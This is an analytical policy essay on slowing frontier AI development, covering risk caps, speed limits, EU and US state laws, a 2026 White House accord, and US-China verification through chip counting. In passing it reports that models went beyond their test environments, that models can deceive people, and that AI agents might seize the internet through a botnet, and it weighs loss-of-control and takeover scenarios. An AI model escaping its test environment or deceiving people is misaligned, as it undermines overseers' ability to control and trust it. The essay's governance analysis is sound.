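The cap has to cover all companies and all their decisions together. If a government will accept a total 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from three equally dangerous companies, each company may create a risk of only about 3.5 per cent over the whole period. If the government instead allows a 1 per cent risk for each new model, and each company builds ten, the total chance reaches about 26 per cent, even though every model met the standard.

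Nobody can yet estimate such risks to within a few percentage points. Honest assessors might have to reject every safety case for a very advanced model, which would turn a strict cap into a halt. Assessors who depended on developers for work would be tempted to report a risk just below the limit.

### Limiting speed directly

A speed limit applies even when nobody can show that a particular model is dangerous. The common rule in Gan's model limits the share of computing power that each laboratory uses for capability research. Amodei's proposed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

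To enforce Gan's version, a regulator would have to know how each company was using its chips. Many experiments improve both safety and capability, so a company could describe much of its capability research as safety work.

Cheating also saves a lab more time when the limit is stricter, so a strict limit needs much closer inspection than a loose one. According to Gan's formula, a lab that spends half its computing power on capability research finishes only about 3 days sooner if it secretly raises that share by one percentage point. If a rule holds every lab to 7.7 per cent, the same extra point saves about 26 days.

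### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the strongest powers of any government discussed here. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it would largely not cover a model that a company used only for its own research in the United States.

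California's SB 53 is in force and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a leading developer could easily afford.

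New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a related measure, SB 315, which OpenAI's proposal describes as sharing common requirements with the California and New York laws.

These state laws mainly require disclosure. A company that publishes its framework, follows it and reports incidents can develop models as quickly as it likes. The European Commission can act against a particular model, but the AI Act sets no general limit on speed either.

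The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models. Under this framework, developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would create some binding duties. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on certain internal models, including any that had shown, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research. Both bills would therefore cover internal models that a licence for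 release would not.

OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws at once, but the federal tests and auditors would take years to create, so neither system would work for some time. Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### The White House Accord

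On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump published the two-page text on Truth Social, his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

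1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

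The clause on hacking followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had gone beyond their test environments.

The accord imposes no penalties or legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported on the day of the signing that the accord raised questions about enforcement.

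The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created five days later, reports to him and his chief of staff. According to Fortune, its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On 3 December the Force met the companies and agreed the first dates, which CNA lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
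| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim to" have a board committee meet and review compliance |

The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check companies against. The commitment on board committees is also weaker than the others, although these committees are supposed to make sure companies fix the faults auditors find. A company that missed all three deadlines would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no penalty under the accord.

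### Why audits alone may not slow the race

Gan applies the model of three racing laboratories to the accord and finds that the accord would not slow them. Each lab could still choose how much computing power to spend on capability research, and would gain as much as before from finishing early. In the model, the audits can reduce the danger only by getting labs to do more or better safety research.

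Labs would offset part of this gain by speeding up. If the audits led every lab to double its safety research, from 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 67.5 per cent.

Making the four layers compulsory would not change this result, because each lab would still choose its own speed. Labs would not keep to a voluntary speed limit either, because each would gain by breaking it.

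A binding limit would help even if AI were less dangerous. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, Gan's common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent.

The finding about the accord depends on assuming that audits affect only safety research. Real audits could also cause delays, for example if a board committee halted training until staff fixed a fault. Audits might also encourage restraint by showing labs sooner what their rivals are doing, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators could. But the accord does little to provide this benefit because it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

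### The case for pacing

In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies have called on governments to slow frontier development. The debate centres on AI that does AI research, since each improvement could make the next one come sooner. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this automation would speed up AI development or whether it would create severe risks.

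Amodei is more alarmed. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

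Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He argues that an extra year or two for such work could greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's main scenario, however, the chance of catastrophe is still near one half after an extra year.

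Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible, and training would continue throughout the plan.

The second step needs government help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The accord's commitments do not cover speed, but even its regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standards work case by case, and suggests treating rules on safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output.

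In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier AI in general. Unlike the accord, this framework would limit speed as well as check safety work.

Some critics accept that the race is dangerous but distrust those warning about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's argument does not require companies to set the limits, and he says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. A government would still need its own experts,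 or it would end up approving whatever the companies proposed.

Thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or how he would discover that it could not. Amodei has promised to stop in that case, but the promise means little if nobody knows what evidence would make him stop.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not slow recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies.

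### The Institute for Progress's narrower plan

The Institute for Progress is not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, partly because governments might regulate badly. It still wants the United States to prepare, because the risks could be serious and a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose five criteria for any intervention:

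- It should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- It should not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

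If pacing became necessary, the government would first define the point at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. Once companies passed that point, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Most of the 23 recommendations are preparations for pacing, such as giving officials more expertise and developing ways to verify agreements.

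The plan would sacrifice less than an immediate speed limit if the danger turned out to be small. Although cautious, it resembles Gan's common rule in moving computing power from capability research to customers. But the incentives would have to outweigh the prize for winning the race, which is the main reason labs hurry in Gan's model.

The threshold is another weak point. Fatima Faisal Khan observes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. If it began suddenly, companies could pass the threshold before officials noticed, leaving less time to respond.

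Fist and colleagues address this partly by urging companies to publish how far they have automated their own research, but they would not make such disclosure compulsory. The legal duties they favour cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the rules that models follow. A company approaching the threshold could therefore withhold the information that would reveal it.

### Do rules protect the leading companies?

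Rules can protect large companies by making it expensive for others to compete. OpenAI says its framework should spare startups, but Khan describes the audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it tried to join the leaders. The effect on competition would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid for the audits and tests.

Smaller developers have similar worries about the federal testing framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Companies that publish their models' weights did not know whether they could submit those models for testing. If they could not, customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. A developer's staff might also have limited access to a model during the thirty-day review, which would be harder on a company with only one advanced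 model.

Governments can reduce these costs. California's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its stricter requirements. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so the government could also test the models itself. Khan thinks this might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If taxpayers covered the cost, startups would not have to pay for testing.

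If a speed limit makes every company advance at the same pace, no amount of money will help those behind catch up with the leader. A rule could let them move faster until they reached the frontier, but in Gan's model each additional racer makes the others hurry. Keeping newcomers out might therefore make the race safer while leaving more power with the companies already in it.

### Would slowing down help China?

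American rules do not bind Chinese developers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Amodei gave Beijing some reason for suspicion, because he wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead, to gain time and strengthen the country's negotiating position.

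A longer American lead would allow more pacing, but trying to extend it could convince China that it has to race. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, so it cannot show which effect is larger. In the model, the common rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent takes 51 months longer than the race. If the American lead is shorter than that, the United States could follow the rule and stay ahead only if China slowed down too.

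## How rival states could check each other's restraint

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. Without it, either government might fear that the other had a secret project and start its own. Most verification proposals focus on AI chips because they are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model.

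In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe how rival states could check each other's restraint. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

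Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips each country had. New chips are easier to count than chips already in use, because only a few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them. To find those already in use, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers.

American export controls make China's chips harder to count. Nvidia keeps records of the chips it sells to China under licence, but the US government may know much less about chips that China makes itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tries to develop its own. Tighter controls may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China more reason to make its own chips.

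A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres, a practice the US Commerce Department restricted on 16 November. A treaty would therefore have to record the users of large data centres as well as their owners.

Electricity use helps inspectors find large sites. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and inspectors could demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A state that wanted to cheat could divide a large stock of chips among many such sites, though training one model across them would be slower because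 the chips must keep exchanging results.

### Checking what the chips are doing

MIRI's draft treaty sets limits on the total number of operations used to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the upper limit in about 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small groups of chips, or at least make sure that nobody was using them for training.

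Once inspectors had found the chips, they would first check whether the owner was training a new model or running an existing one. Large groups of chips usually exchange much more data when training a model than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could measure that traffic or limit the connections between groups. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model generates huge numbers of answers during training, much as it would for users.

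Inspectors could check a permitted training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it and comparing the results with the developer's records. This would show whether the developer had described the calculations honestly, but not necessarily what they were for. An experiment that helps researchers understand a dangerous model might also help them build a stronger one.

### How much a cheater could gain

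Suppose a country owns 5 million advanced chips and would make one year's worth of progress each year if it used them all. It signs an agreement to halt frontier research but secretly keeps using a fraction h of them. If its pace were proportional to its computing power, it would need 1/h years to gain a one-year lead. Gan assumes that pace rises with the square root of computing power, which would shorten the time to 1/√h years.

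Now suppose the agreement slows research instead of stopping it. The two countries publish their results, and their open research uses as much computing power as 10 per cent of the cheater's stock. The cheater can build on that research, so its hidden chips add

√(0.1 + h) − √0.1

to its annual progress, where 1 is full speed. The table shows how long it would need for a one-year lead.

| Chips hidden | Halt, proportional pace | Halt, square-root pace | Slowdown, square-root pace |
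|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (50,000) | 100 years | 10 years | 65 years |
| 5% (250,000) | 20 years | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| 10% (500,000) | 10 years | 3.2 years | 7.6 years |
| 20% (1 million) | 5 years | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |

A country with hidden chips gains a lead more slowly during a slowdown than when research has stopped because, under the square-root rule, extra computing power adds less when research is already under way. This doesn't make a slowdown safer overall, because open research continues to bring both countries closer to dangerous systems, and a smaller lead might then be enough to matter.

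Inspectors need to discover cheating while the other country still has time to respond, which doesn't require finding every chip. If a country hides 5 per cent of its chips during a halt, inspectors have up to 4.5 years to find them under the square-root rule, and less if a smaller lead would be decisive. The cheater would also struggle to replace its old chips if inspectors were tracking new ones.

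A country that is already ahead needs less time to gain a given lead by cheating on a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. With that head start, the United States could reach a one-year lead in about 2.2 years by hiding 5 per cent of its chips during a halt. China would need about 6.7 years because it would have to catch up first. China might therefore reasonably demand stricter inspections than the United States would need.

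### Seeing enough without exposing secrets

Inspections that reassure a rival can also give it useful information. A complete list of data centres could guide an attack, and anyone who examines training code may learn how to copy it. The country with better methods has more to lose. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead.

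One compromise would limit inspectors to physical measurements, such as power use, the number of chips and the traffic between them. Another would use sealed equipment, examined by both countries, to show whether a training run had broken the rules without revealing the code. But each country might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the equipment, and neither is likely to admit inspectors to its most secret military sites.

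The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids part of this problem by making all research transparent, since inspectors can't steal methods that developers have already published.

### A managed slowdown or a halt

The AI Futures Project says Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Semafor, frontier development would stop for a couple of years under the plan, but data centres would keep expanding and existing AI would bring rapid economic growth. Under the table's assumptions, a country that hid 5 per cent of its chips for ten years would gain a lead of about eight months.

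MIRI's proposed treaty could last for decades. It would ban new models at a scale that developers have already passed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models. A council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other major powers could join later.

The plans differ mainly over whether anyone could judge that a stronger model was safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align very advanced AI, so their plan would stop its development. The AI Futures Project expects careful research on successive models to help solve the problem.

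MIRI's limit is easier to interpret because any training run above it would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. But the limit is so low that a developer could exceed it with a small hidden stock of chips. Plan A would allow more, so inspectors would have to judge whether a lot of complicated work was acceptable.

Both plans need political will that doesn't yet exist. Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal also lacks the political will it needs, and they describe how governments could adopt it in stages. Those governments would also need nearly every other country to join, because Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a developer somewhere else would reach the frontier in a couple of years.

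### How an agreement could fail

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Suppose the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability halved each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 in just under seven years, and MIRI's treaty would no longer ban it. After a little over 13 years it would need 10^22, and the treaty would no longer require anyone to monitor its training.

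Governments could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to watch more and more ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which are less reliable than counting chips because a few researchers can develop an idea with little equipment.

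Either government could also leave the treaty. Under Plan A, each country would have many more chips by then, and whoever found a much better algorithm could use it on all of them. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thought this might often gain 15 to 30 years. Another interpreted Plan A as slowing AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead before the treaty's eventual collapse.

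MIRI's proposed treaty would leave fewer advanced models to build on if it collapsed. But the chips would still be in some state's territory, and that state could expel the inspectors and restart training. The faster it could do this, the less the agreement would reassure its rival.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to gaining control of the world through AI, its rivals could hack its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected sabotage.

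Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

A strategy of sabotaging rival projects requires less trust than a treaty, but almost as much information. A country has to find a rival's project and judge when it is close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. Sabotage also has to work before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Governments have badly misjudged their rivals' weapons before, so some attacks would probably be based on false alarms. Destroying a data centre might not stop a project if copies of the model survived elsewhere.

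The threat of sabotage could also make accidents more dangerous. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how one government could convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That would be even harder if both governments had openly prepared to sabotage each other's AI.

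### Keeping a democratic lead

Dario Amodei proposed a different strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, secure its chip supply and restrict its adversaries' access to chips. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. This strategy would not require inspecting Chinese laboratories, but the coalition would still need to know how far ahead it was.

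Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that this would be a suicide race, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would be a disaster for the winner too. He proposed that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, including a ban on AGI they could not control. Each would do so out of self-interest, and together they would press other countries to follow.

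The disagreement is about whether the coalition could use its lead to make AI safe before a rival caught up. A six-month lead would probably be too short if alignment turned out to be hard. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Tegmark's approach would need less verification, because a government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have no reason to build it secretly. But both governments would have to be convinced of the danger and stay convinced. A participant in the discussion of Plan A thought this would be much harder than agreeing to a treaty that each side could check. A leader who believed that his own scientists had solved the control problem might see the rival's restraint as an opportunity.

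### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, China and the United States held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, though the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

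The statements do not define "incident". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

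China seems to want rules that go further than the United States does. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from the Chinese social media account 玉渊谭天, reports that a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side expected the November round to address specific problems. The article suggests common definitions of severe risk, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in control.

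Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be harder to check than the number of chips a country has, because software can give an order automatically even if a person appears to approve it.

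The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change from September, when Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the joint guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin.

The official exchange due by November was a separate event. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. It is unclear whether it took place.

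Even a working incident channel would not verify restraint, because governments would choose what to report, and one hiding a project would have no reason to disclose it. The channel could still help prevent a war over an accident, and the officials who ran it might learn enough about each other's systems to negotiate a stronger agreement. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

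## How to judge an intermediate regime against the alternatives

A policy isn't right merely because it lies between two bad ones. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that anyone who builds superintelligence soon will, by default, lose control of it. If they are right, a state project and a free market would both end in disaster, and so would a regulated market that built superintelligence three years later.

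Which regimes count as intermediate also depends on which extremes one picks. Licensed private development looks moderate compared with a closed project and unrestrained competition, but permissive compared with a worldwide halt.

### When a mixture beats both extremes

A mixture beats both extremes if the first limits on competition remove much of its danger before state control adds much of its own. Let c be the degree of state control, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the total danger, in per cent, is

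20(1 − c)² + 20c²

The first term is the danger from competition and the second is the danger from state control. The total is 20 at either extreme and 10 halfway between them. If each danger instead changed in direct proportion to c, the total would be 20 everywhere, and the middle would have no advantage. If a small dose of either extreme brought most of its danger, the total might be

20√(1 − c) + 20√c

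Halfway would then be the worst place to stop, with a danger of about 28.

A rule requiring developers to run dangerous tests on isolated computers removes a lot of danger and gives officials little power they could abuse.

An intermediate regime can combine the problems of secrecy and competition. For example, a government might order companies to keep their research confidential but leave them unable to stop foreign spies. Rivals would get the methods, so the race would stay close, while outside scientists could not check the research for faults. Similarly, a government that paid several companies to race a foreign power could combine political fear with commercial haste.

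### Seven criteria

Belfield lists seven properties that a project to build advanced AI should have, and ranks three kinds of Western project on each. A rank of 1 is best.

| Criterion | What it requires | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | People who might misuse the system can't steal it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
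| Safe | Nobody deploys the system until rigorous tests show that it is aligned | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Developers don't race in ways that lead to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Other states have little reason to threaten or start a war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The owner can't easily use the system to manipulate people or take power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

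Adding up the ranks gives the allied project 10 and the other two 16 each, but these totals can mislead. A rank doesn't show the size of a gap, so a small advantage in legitimacy would count as much as a large one in safety. Some criteria also overlap. A project that avoids racing will probably be safer too, and adding the ranks would count that advantage twice. Feasibility differs from the other criteria because a project can't protect anyone unless it happens.

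Belfield presents the ranking as a contribution to the debate and does not claim to settle it. The criteria are most useful as a checklist for estimating the probability of each harm. Safety and the absence of a race affect the risk of losing control of AI, peacefulness affects the risk of war, the owner's conduct affects the risk of a seizure of power, and security affects the risk of misuse by outsiders. Legitimacy and feasibility affect whether a regime can begin and whether it lasts. Legitimacy also matters for its own sake, so people could be right to reject even the regime with the lowest risk.

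### A worked comparison

The method is to estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe under each regime over the same period, combine the estimates, and then ask whether each regime would last. This table illustrates the method with invented numbers.

| Catastrophe | Closed project | Unrestrained competition | Intermediate regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| War | 6% | 3% | 3% |
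| Seizure of power | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Misuse | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| At least one of these | 24% | 27% | 17% |

If the four risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. For the closed project, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.98) = 0.237

The risks are probably not independent, since a war could also make developers careless. But the ranking is the same under both extreme assumptions. The totals would be 26, 30 and 18 per cent if no two catastrophes could occur together, and 10, 15 and 8 per cent if the smaller ones occurred only when the largest did.

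The totals also treat all four catastrophes as equally bad. With these numbers, a person would prefer the closed project only if they considered misuse more than about five times as bad as each of the others.

The intermediate regime has the lowest total risk here because the table assigns it low risks, so the example is not evidence about real regimes. It does show what supporters of such a regime have to establish. If every risk were halfway between the two extremes, the total would be about 25 per cent, which is worse than the closed project. Even a regime that matched the better extreme on every risk would total about 18 per cent. To reach 17 per cent, the intermediate regime has to make loss of control less likely than it is under either extreme, which would require a measure that neither uses, such as pacing.

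### Will the regime last?

Suppose the intermediate regime might collapse into a disorderly race with a total risk of 30 per cent. If the chance of collapse is q, its overall risk is

16.9 + 13.1q

This reaches the closed project's 23.7 per cent when q is about 0.52, so the intermediate regime is safer than the closed project only if its chance of collapse is below about 52 per cent. It is safer than unrestrained competition if that chance is below about 78 per cent.

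That seemingly comfortable margin depends heavily on a few guesses. If the disorderly race carried a risk of 50 per cent instead of 30, the threshold would fall from 52 to 21 per cent. The next table varies only the intermediate regime's risk of losing control.

| Loss of control under the intermediate regime | Total risk if it lasts | Chance of collapse at which the closed project becomes safer |
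|---|---|---|
| 8% | 17% | 52% |
| 10% | 19% | 44% |
| 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 15% | 23% | 7% |

If the risk of losing control were 16 per cent, the intermediate regime would be worse than the closed project even if it never collapsed. Nobody can estimate that risk precisely enough to tell 8 per cent from 16.

How long a regime must last also matters. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 51 per cent chance of collapsing within 14 years, about as long as the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would have to last.

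The same test applies to the extremes. A closed project could also collapse, for instance if a rival stole its models and began to race. If the chance of this were 20 per cent and the resulting race were as dangerous as one following the intermediate regime's collapse, the intermediate regime could have up to a 62 per cent chance of collapse and still be no worse than the closed project.

A regime is more likely to last if its members would rather stay than leave. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between states and finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, to the model could create the conditions for cooperation. That would help a regime whose members all take those dangers seriously, but a change of government in one member state might be enough to end it.

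### MIRI's map of the alternatives

Barnett and Scher belong to MIRI, which favours a halt. They describe four courses the world might take and rate the danger of each. "Bad lock-in" means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
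| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, not measurements. They also describe each course roughly as if it were already under way. They leave out the main weakness Barnett and Scher list for a halt, which is that it would be difficult to implement.

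Supporters of a halt must believe that making advanced AI safe could take decades, that enough governments will agree to wait, and that inspectors can enforce the ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could bring governments round as they come to fear uncontrolled AI. It cites a 2023 poll in which about 60 per cent of respondents supported a six-month pause, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk the same year. But that pause is much shorter than the decades a halt might need to last, and the governments followed the declaration with research institutes rather than bans.

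Supporters of a halt must also accept its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more of these openings. A halt also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending it once there is a single global project to develop AI cautiously. That project could become more powerful than any of its members. And if the treaty required a particular state to join before the halt could end, that state could prolong the halt by staying out.

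**A national project.** Barnett and Scher list seven things it would have to do:

- keep its lead
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome technical limits
- avoid building misaligned AI
- turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries
- prevent a seizure of power at home

If each of the seven items on the list had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be only 48 per cent. Some failures would be harmless, since a project that never built superintelligence would not lose control of it. Supporters must still believe either that success is likely on the items where failure would be dangerous, or that a rival's victory would be worse than a failed attempt.

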